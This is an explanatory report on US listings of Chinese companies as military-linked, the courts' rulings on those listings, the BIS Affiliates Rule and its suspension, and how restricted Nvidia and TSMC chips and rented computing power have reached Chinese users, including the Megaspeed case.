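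In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing of Xiaomi. He read "affiliated" to mean that the ministry or the PLA effectively controlled the company or shared an owner with it. He found that an award that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received did not show either. Two months later, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Contreras (2021) blocked the listing of a mapping company on the same reading of the law.

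Those victories now do little to help other companies. Congress replaced the old law with Section 1260H, whose 2024 definition of affiliation requires only a close association, which may be informal. A company can no longer win just by showing that nobody in the Chinese government controls it.

In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the Pentagon's listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars (*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2025), and DJI (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2025). He did not accept all of the Pentagon's arguments, and held, for example, that a state body must have some control over a company, not just shares in it, to count as an owner. But DJI's role in military-civil fusion was enough on its own to justify its listing, as the law firm White & Case explained. Friedman thought it irrelevant that DJI forbids military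 use of its drones, because the technology has substantial military uses.

If making a product with substantial military uses is enough for a company to count as contributing to China's defence industry, then almost any developer of a capable language model would count, whoever its customers are.

Three more rulings followed within two weeks in August 2026. The first concerned WuXi AppTec. Judge James Boasberg accepted that courts should be extremely deferential to the Pentagon on national security, and then found that all three of its reasons misread their own sources:

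- **Ownership by SASAC.** The Pentagon said that a fund of the state aircraft maker AVIC owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi. In fact WuXi's shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund. By WuXi's calculation, a stake of the size the Pentagon claimed would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets, and the real one was worth about $200,000.
- **Affiliation with SASTIND.** The Pentagon said that WuXi had won approval for studies in partnership with five universities under SASTIND's supervision. The source was a table of drug trials. It named other organisations, mostly foreign drug companies, as the applicants, and WuXi only as a third-party laboratory.
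- **Affiliation with the PLA.** The evidence was one more row of the same table. The Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied to run a trial at a PLA hospital, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three laboratories that would process samples.

The table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a trial at a hospital of one of the five universities. Boasberg pointed out that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. He also doubted that the law covers "indirect affiliation", since "directly or indirectly" seems to apply only to ownership and control. But he did not need to decide that, or whether a laboratory's small part in such a trial could ever amount to a close association.

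Boasberg issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a decision while the case continues. According to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), the Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November but reserved the right to list it again.

A week after the WuXi ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington decided DJI's case. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for three judges that the "substantial evidence" the Pentagon needs is not a high bar. The Pentagon had found that DJI knowingly received state help through military industrial planning. Its public evidence was a news article reporting that China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres receive tax breaks and subsidies of 5 to 15 million yuan.

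DJI argued that this showed only that it could have received the benefits. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had received them, and gave no weight to an unsupported denial from its lawyers. DJI also complained that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia's Chinese venture had the same status but were not on the list. The judges answered that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every comparable company before it lists one.

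However, both sides in the case agreed that the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation on this point except for the heading. Friedman had relied instead on facts from elsewhere in the file, but the appeals court said he could not, because a judge has to assess the reasons an agency actually gave. The case went back to the lower court, which may read the classified version, and DJI stays on the list in the meantime. The appeals court did not say whether selling a product with military uses is enough to count as contributing to the defence industry.

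The Pentagon's evidence was thin in both the DJI and WuXi cases. The rulings differed because the article on DJI supported the Pentagon's inference, while the documents on WuXi contradicted the Pentagon's description of them. Judges will apparently accept weak evidence of a military link as long as officials have read it correctly and recorded their reasoning.

Hesai's appeal was about procedure. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the listing becomes final. A listing harms a company's reputation and automatically bars it from some government contracts, and these two effects together entitle it to a fair process under the Constitution. DJI had lost on this issue four days earlier because it argued instead that the listing had all but driven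 it out of its trade, which was implausible given that it is the world's leading drone maker.

The Pentagon objected that a company with advance notice might hide its ownership or move assets into new firms. The worry is reasonable in general, because Chinese ownership can be opaque. But the judges saw no sign that Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so. They did not rule out delaying notice where the Pentagon can show a specific need.

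Hesai gained very little from the ruling in practice. The court left Hesai's 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process, and the Pentagon had already listed the company again in June 2026. Other companies may gain more, because they should now be able to catch an error like the one about WuXi's shares before the Pentagon publishes it.

### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued the US Department of Defense in a federal court in California on 23 June 2026. The company disputes the evidence and the process, and argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. It also argues that the ban on sharing lobbyists with Pentagon contractors violates its right to free speech.

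The court has so far dealt only with the lobbying ban. *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Washington's most powerful lobbying firms had rushed to drop Alibaba and other listed Chinese companies. In early July the ban was suspended for Alibaba. *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented this as a reprieve from the judge, but the Pentagon had agreed to the suspension.

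On 26 October Judge Eumi Lee granted a preliminary injunction that bars the government from refusing Pentagon contracts to companies because they use lobbying firms that also work for Alibaba, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The injunction did not take Alibaba off the list or address whether it has military ties, and no ruling on the listing had appeared by early December. Two BYD subsidiaries had filed a similar suit in September.

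The August rulings help Alibaba somewhat, although a Californian court does not have to follow them. One of the Pentagon's reasons, that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC", is the kind that Boasberg doubted the law allows. The other, affiliation with MIIT, has clearer support in the law's text. Much will depend on whether the internal report behind those two short sentences describes a closer relationship than every Chinese internet company has with its regulator. If Alibaba wins only on procedure, it could end up like Hesai, with a right to respond and its name still on the list.

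### Taiwan, Japan and the European Union

Taiwan's approach is the closest to the Entity List. Its trade authority keeps a list of foreign organisations, and Taiwanese companies need a permit to send them strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, citing arms proliferation and national security. The decision was unusually significant because Taiwan dominates chipmaking.

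Japan's economy ministry publishes a Foreign End User List, which focuses on weapons of mass destruction and missiles. The list includes some of the Seven Sons and Chinese nuclear and missile organisations. Exports to a listed organisation are not banned, but the exporter must apply for a licence unless it is clear that the goods will not be used for weapons. A firm that sells the PLA office software or translation tools would not obviously belong on such a list.

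The European Union has no general list of companies linked to the PLA. It does name Chinese companies in its sanctions against Russia, and bars European firms from sending them dual-use goods, with narrow exceptions. To be listed, a company must support Russia's military and arms industry, and all member states must agree. A Chinese drone maker can therefore be listed for selling parts to Russia, but not for supplying the PLA.

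## Does listing a company reach its subsidiaries and successors?

As of December 2026, putting a company on the Entity List does not by itself restrict its subsidiaries. BIS treats a legally separate subsidiary as a separate buyer, even if the listed parent owns all of it. BIS changed this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. The rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it as part of a trade deal with China.

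### What a listing covers

Under the long-standing rule, which applies again during the suspension, a listing covers a related company only if it is not "legally distinct" from the listed one. The listing therefore covers a branch office, even one that trades under another name, but not a separately registered subsidiary. An exporter can treat such a subsidiary like any other Chinese buyer unless BIS has listed it too. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it abandoned this standard because it feared listed companies would set up new firms to deceive exporters, and because listing such firms one at a time took a lot of effort.

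BIS warns that using a subsidiary as a front to buy goods for its listed parent would probably break the rules, according to Kharon (2025), a firm that sells data on business risks. BIS also urges exporters who know that a customer belongs to a listed group to check where the goods will end up. But when a subsidiary is buying for its own factory, an exporter can lawfully sell it many goods that the parent could not buy without a licence.

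Large groups have more subsidiaries than BIS has managed to list. BIS listed Huawei in 2019 along with 68 of its non-US affiliates, according to the law firm Steptoe. Berman and Chen reported in The Wire China that Huawei still had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries in the summer of 2025 that the restrictions did not cover.

BIS can list a parent company years before it lists the subsidiaries. It listed Inspur Group, a state-controlled technology group, in March 2023 for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation, but did not list six of the group's subsidiaries until 25 March 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chinese Companies Added to the US Blacklist in 2025* (2025) names Inspur Electronic Information Industry as one of the six. This company makes the group's AI servers, so it was probably the part of Inspur that most needed American components. For the two years between the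 listings, it could still buy ordinary server processors and the weaker AI chips that didn't need a licence for China. The country-wide control already covered the most advanced chips.

Kharon found another Inspur subsidiary, Haucore, in Chinese procurement records. As late as the summer of 2024, more than a year after Inspur's listing, Haucore was receiving chip-making equipment from Western companies. It got a vacuum deposition machine from California, a photolithography machine from Germany and plasma etching technology from Britain. In 2021, Haucore supplied a laser diode to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons laboratory.

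These records show that a listed group's subsidiary kept buying sensitive equipment and had sold to a weapons laboratory, but not that Haucore passed any of the equipment to Inspur or that the sales were illegal. American rules may not have applied to the German and British machines.

Defence conglomerates present the same difficulty on a larger scale. CETC has hundreds of subsidiaries, and BIS has listed parts of the group separately, including its 54th Research Institute and, since December 2022, its Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering. McFaul and colleagues found that these two institutes together won 12 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Listing one institute does not restrict the others, so an exporter has to know which part of CETC is buying.

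### New companies and management buyouts

People who ran a listed company can also start a new one that it doesn't own. BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019. Former Sugon executives soon founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers, The New York Times reported in 2024. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after it was founded.

A listed company can also sell a unit to insiders. iFlytek, which BIS listed in 2019, reportedly gave up its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021. iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group, according to a May 2021 report that McFaul and colleagues cite. iFlytek Digital later won 20 PLA contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system, the kind of product iFlytek is known for.

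iFlytek Digital had little to gain from this sale under the Entity List rules of the time, because it was a separate legal entity and already fell outside iFlytek's listing. The sale may have been meant to distance iFlytek from military work or to prepare for stricter American rules on ownership. It could also have had an ordinary business reason.

Some companies sell a business without leaving insiders in charge. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a state-owned company in Shenzhen, and said it would keep no shares and have no say in management. Honor could soon buy American chips again. If Huawei really gave up control, the American restrictions had deprived it of a large business, as intended. Neither iFlytek nor Huawei appears in the shareholder register of the business it sold, so an exporter needs other evidence to tell whether the separation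 is real.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule borrows its threshold from the US Treasury, which has long applied financial sanctions to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. For a foreign company that is not on the Entity List, the exporter adds up the shares that listed companies own. If the total is 50 per cent or more, the company is restricted too. The exporter then counts that company's shareholdings in full when checking the companies in which it holds shares, and so on down the chain.

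| Ownership | Shares that count | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed A owns 30% of X and listed B owns 20% | 30 + 20 = 50% | Yes |
| Listed A owns 49% of X; unlisted investors own the rest | 49% | No |
| Listed A owns 60% of X; X owns 50% of Y | 60% of X, then 50% of Y | Yes, to both X and Y |
| Listed A owns 49% of X; X owns all of Y | 49% of X, then none of Y | No, to both |

The first case works like an example in the rule, where two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of another company. The threshold is "50 percent or more", so their combined half is enough. If the owners face different restrictions, the stricter set applies to the whole company. For example, if BIS presumes denial for B but decides case by case for A, it presumes denial for X, even though B owns only 20 per cent.

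The rule does not apply automatically to a company that is 49 per cent owned by a listed company, but it would if any other listed company owned a further 1 per cent. BIS calls significant minority stakes and overlapping board members "red flags" that the exporter has to investigate. It can also list the 49 per cent-owned company by name if it has enough evidence.

In the third case, X is restricted because A owns more than half of it, so all of X's 50 per cent stake in Y counts. The rule doesn't multiply the stakes, which would give A only 30 per cent of Y (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Kharon's guide to the rule describes the calculation as "resetting" at each level. In the fourth case, A has a larger economic interest in Y, 49 per cent, but the rule does not apply because X is not restricted.

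The rule covers subsidiaries in any country except the United States. It does not cover a listed company's parent. If BIS lists one CETC institute, for example, the rule adds the companies that the institute owns, but not CETC or its other institutes. The rule also covers companies at least half owned by firms on the Military End-User List or by some types of sanctioned parties.

A subsidiary also inherits any footnote that makes its owner subject to a broader foreign direct product rule. Foreign-made goods that the subsidiary previously bought without a licence could then require one. Subsidiaries can ask the interagency committee that manages the Entity List for an exemption, and the committee may grant one if it sees no significant risk that goods will go to the listed owner.

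### Control without half the shares

No equity threshold covers every form of control. If a listed company holds a 1 per cent golden share in a start-up, the Affiliates Rule does not apply, whatever powers come with the share. BIS has invited comments on a lower threshold, but a threshold of 25 or even 10 per cent would not cover the golden share. A threshold of 1 per cent would, but it would also cover companies in which listed firms have made only small passive investments. It would not cover control by contract, as in a variable interest entity, because the controlling company's stake can be zero.

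Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Berman and Chen that 1 per cent can mean control in practice, and that many Chinese companies could quickly restructure to avoid the rule. This would be easier for a founder who can transfer shares to a trusted relative or colleague than for a publicly traded company, which would have to disclose the sale and perhaps explain it to other shareholders.

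A shareholder can control a company with a stake below the threshold. Inspur Group has in recent years held only about a third of Inspur Electronic Information, its main server maker, which is enough to control a company with many small shareholders. Under the Affiliates Rule, the group's listing would not have covered the server maker, and BIS would still have had to name it. The rule also wouldn't cover a company like iFlytek Digital if its owners were executives who are not on any of the relevant lists.

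The rule treats state-owned and private companies the same, because the Chinese state is not on the Entity List. An unlisted state fund could own all of an AI company without triggering the rule. The rule also doesn't apply to Alibaba's Singapore unit, because Alibaba is not on the Entity List either.

### How many companies would it cover?

The data company WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities in October 2025, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. But the 20,000 figure includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number of potential buyers is lower. About a third of the listed companies had at least one active subsidiary above the threshold. WireScreen sells the ownership data that exporters would need to comply, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the rule's reach.

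Kharon, which sells similar data, expected the rule to affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in business centres such as the European Union and Britain, The Sun (Malaysia) reported.

BIS expected the main change to add only about 170 licence applications a year. It later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid 245 applications. These figures are compatible with WireScreen's count of companies, which overstates how much trade the rule would affect because many subsidiaries never buy American goods. The application figures also leave out sales that exporters abandon, as they often do when they expect BIS to refuse a licence.

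### The arguments for and against

Supporters think a list of names will always be out of date. Kharon quotes the former BIS enforcement chief Matthew Axelrod, who said it was "easy" for a listed company to set up a different subsidiary. Steptoe says that BIS also has to add existing subsidiaries one by one, and that the delay gives foreign adversaries an opportunity.

Shanghai Suochen, an engineering software company, is a good example for supporters of the Affiliates Rule. BIS listed the company and one direct subsidiary in 2025 for developing software for customers in China's military industry. Kharon then identified several unlisted companies further down the ownership chain that had done business with military customers, including the PLA, for years. The Affiliates Rule would have covered them as soon as BIS listed the parent. Under the legal-entity rule, BIS would have had to find each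 one and make a case against it.

Exporters object that the Affiliates Rule makes them investigate who owns their customers. Before, they could search for a customer's name in the government's screening list, but that list is no longer complete. If they know that a listed company owns part of a customer but not how much, they must establish the share, apply for a licence or find an exception. They can also be liable for an illegal sale even if they did not know about the ownership. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called these obligations "eye-popping" in *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*.

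BIS replied that companies should already be making such ownership checks for the Treasury's sanctions. That is reasonable for banks and multinationals, but less so for a small manufacturer whose sales to China have rarely raised sanctions questions. BIS acknowledged that compliance would take more time and money when ownership information is scarce, as it often is for offshore holding companies.

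Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Berman and Chen that the rule could have a substantial "chilling effect" beyond the companies it legally covers. An exporter who can't rule out a listed owner may refuse the order. Such refusals could stop some diversion, but exporters would also lose sales to firms with no military connection.

The Affiliates Rule also makes the Entity List a poorer guide to what companies do. BIS needs specific facts to list a company by name, but the rule restricts subsidiaries based on ownership alone. A CETC subsidiary that makes power-plant equipment would face the same restrictions as the listed institute that owned it, unless the committee granted an exemption. This may be a sensible precaution if the parent can take whatever the subsidiary buys, but it is not evidence that the subsidiary works for the PLA.

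### In force for six weeks

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. A month later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan and agreed to a trade truce. The United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended broad rare-earth export controls it had announced in October. Although the deal was with China, Paul, Weiss (2025), a law firm, understood the suspension to cover the whole rule, so it would also benefit subsidiaries of listed companies in Russia and elsewhere.

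The restrictions were originally due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). But Chinese and American negotiators met again in September 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled that the pause would continue while the two sides worked on a broader deal. Days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

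In 2025, BIS said that national security required the Affiliates Rule or something stricter. It has since set the rule aside twice during trade negotiations, without yet considering the public comments it received. These decisions show that the White House is willing to trade the rule for Chinese concessions, though they don't prove that BIS was wrong about the risk. Exporters therefore have to prepare for a rule that might return in weeks or be postponed again.

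China has extended some of its own suspensions for similarly short periods. On 9 November 2026 its commerce ministry extended relief by two months for 11 American organisations on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade with China and new investment there. The ministry linked the extension to the September talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). On 24 November China also extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). By early December BIS had announced no further change to the Affiliates Rule, which is due to return after 10 January unless Washington extends the suspension again.

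## How do restricted chips and computing power reach Chinese users?

Many of the known smuggling cases involve a buyer whose owners are not on a list and who passes the goods on. The Affiliates Rule, if it returns, will not catch these buyers, because it applies to those whose owners are listed. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in foreign data centres, which was largely lawful until November 2026. In one very large case, a Taiwanese factory made chips for a little-known Chinese designer, and the chips apparently ended up with Huawei.

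### Resale through intermediaries

The clearest official claim that resold AI chips went to the PLA dates from April 2024, when BIS put four Chinese companies on the Entity List: Linkzol (Beijing) Technology, Xi'an Like Innovative Information Technology, Beijing Anwise Technology and Sitonholy (Tianjin). Kevin Kurland, an export enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were involved in providing AI chips to military modernisation programmes and military intelligence users, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists 4 Chinese firms for helping military get AI chips*.

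The formal notice was vaguer. BIS accused the four of "acquiring and attempting to acquire" American items in support of military modernisation, but gave no details. The public therefore doesn't know how many chips they delivered, if any, or which units were meant to receive them. BIS also listed only the intermediaries, not their customers.

Most of the later cases come from American prosecutors. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. Three of the cases from 2025 give an idea of the range:

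- In August, prosecutors in California charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with exporting Nvidia H100s and other chips without licences. By the prosecutors' account, the goods went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, while the payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China.
- In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
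- In December, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case about H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, which they had exported or tried to export.

The guilty pleas are firm evidence of smuggling, while the other charges are allegations until a court decides them. The defendants are mostly traders and owners of small companies. No PLA unit was publicly identified as the final user in any of the three cases. Prosecutors don't need to identify the final user, because the crime is knowingly exporting the chips without a required licence.

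The largest alleged scheme involves a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. Prosecutors say he worked with an unnamed Southeast Asian company and a "rotating cast" of brokers. Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the company as a Bangkok firm important to Thailand's national AI effort, and reported that the firm was suspected of helping to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. People familiar with the matter said that Alibaba, a large private company, was one of several end customers, but anonymous sources are much weaker evidence than a guilty plea.

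Singapore and Malaysia are conducting their own investigations. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that the authorities were investigating whether Dell and Super Micro servers sent on to Malaysia contained chips barred from China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held the usual eight chips, the total would be more than 7,000.

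American officials were also interested in whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through the two countries, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get them through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but the official offered no documents. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used H800s, a weaker chip, and had bought them lawfully.

A jump in Malaysia's chip imports does not prove smuggling, because Malaysia has a real server industry. NationGate, the only company in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's chips into AI servers, increased its sales by 720 per cent in 2024.

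### Chips made for a hidden customer

Huawei designs its own AI chips but can't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips made abroad with American technology.

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo, which is affiliated with the bitcoin-mining computer maker Bitmain, denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

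The exact number of dies is uncertain. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put it at more than two million, citing government officials. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million. These figures are roughly two and a half to three and a half times what JP Morgan expected Chinese producers to supply to Huawei in all of 2026. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so there could have been enough for 1 to 1.5 million of them, before allowing for defects.

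The physical evidence that TSMC made a die found in a Huawei product is about as good as evidence in this field gets. It is less clear who at Sophgo or TSMC knew where the dies were going. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of more than $1 billion. The penalty would be for making the chips without a licence and would not require proof that TSMC knew about Huawei's involvement.

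Huawei was not a known shareholder of Sophgo, so checking Sophgo's owners would not have exposed the arrangement. The chip itself was a better warning, because a designer from the bitcoin business had ordered what looked like a part for a large AI processor. BIS now requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 it reduced the number of ways a Chinese designer's order can overcome that presumption.

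Both companies in this case are private, and nobody has published a list of who received the finished processors. Some of the Huawei-based servers that Shanxi 100 Trust supplies to the PLA could contain TSMC's dies, but there is no public teardown of one.

### Renting computing power abroad

A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving any hardware to China. For years BIS held that renting out computing time was not an export of the computer. The chips could go to Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent company. Some uses were still restricted. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

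The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a Californian server company part-owned by Inspur, had sold about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H200, to the Indonesian telecom operator Indosat for roughly $100 million. The exporter could truthfully name Indosat as the buyer, but Indosat's customer for the computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up founded by a professor at Fudan University.

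Large private firms seem to have rented the most. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China. This report is more credible than most claims about smuggling because the companies had less to hide. Alibaba's later warning about the new American limits also suggests that foreign computing power mattered to it.

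Universities and state laboratories have rented computing power on a much smaller scale. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed tender documents and found that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. The state-backed Zhejiang Lab also planned to buy Amazon's services. Both used Chinese intermediaries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Renting computing power in these data centres did get around the restrictions, but most of the rentals broke no rule at the time, so counting them as smuggling would be wrong.

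Rented computing power is probably less useful to the PLA than to Chinese developers, because a military network with no internet connection can't use a data centre in Indonesia. The PLA can still benefit if a company trains a model abroad and publishes the weights.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware to rent out, and American investigators suspect that some of it went to China. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company backed by state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. Nvidia gave Megaspeed a sought-after endorsement within four days of its creation. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

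If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, suppliers needed a licence under the headquarters rule even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. American investigators have examined the company's ownership and the possible smuggling. After The New York Times reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any Chinese ties. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but no public document settles the question.

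A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of the New York Times investigation. That supplier was Aivres, the company in the INF Tech case. Inspur Group's listing did not cover Aivres, and even the Affiliates Rule exempts subsidiaries in the United States. A company linked to a listed Chinese group could therefore sell chips to a Singapore firm with Chinese origins without any listed company being in the chain.

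Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, describes how Alibaba's money reached Megaspeed. Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary set up in Singapore in July 2023, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

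A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for rented computing power. Companies that rent out computing power usually want a guaranteed customer before they buy the hardware, and the timing of the payment also fits this account. If the chips stayed outside China, Alibaba was renting computing power abroad, as many Chinese companies lawfully did. The corporate records can't show whether Megaspeed kept to that arrangement or sent some of the chips elsewhere, with or without Alibaba's knowledge.

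The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

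Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia refused to supply it, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so its refusal may not bind everyone who has them in stock. BIS could have restricted those suppliers too by listing Megaspeed, but it did not do so for another seventeen months.

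In early 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks but no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The raid didn't establish where the chips investigators were looking for had gone. They may have been in another country's data centre, in storage, or in China.

Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company. President Trump defended Lutnick,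 saying he was being careful not to upset China.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) sets out the contents of the notice, Federal Register document 2026-23999:

| Company | Location in the notice | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | The main company |
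| Swiftdata | Singapore | Now owns Megaspeed |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Reported to be an Alibaba subsidiary |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Role not explained |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Part of the Megaspeed group |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Part of the Megaspeed group |

Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. (The "PT" in one name is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. The subsidiary that police raided was called PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, so it is unclear whether BIS listed that company or a different one.)

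BIS's stated reason is a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. It did not state in the notice that any diversion had occurred, identify any chips that had reached unauthorised users, or name Apex's parent. Alibaba responded that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. As with BAAI, the denial and the notice could both be correct. Alibaba's denial does not cover rental.

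Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop any chip sales, because BIS had left out the footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. BIS seems right about those chips, since the foreign direct product rule for them applies worldwide. The missing footnote could still matter for less advanced foreign-made equipment.

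On 28 November, after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If the report is accurate, restricted chips have reached a site in China connected to her, but they did not necessarily come from Megaspeed's purchases.

Three days later, Reuters described internal Megaspeed records of contracts for $13.3 billion of restricted Nvidia hardware, some with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) noted that the records did not show that the hardware reached China.

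Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate and announced an audit of its chips. No criminal charges against the company had become public by early December. Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang.

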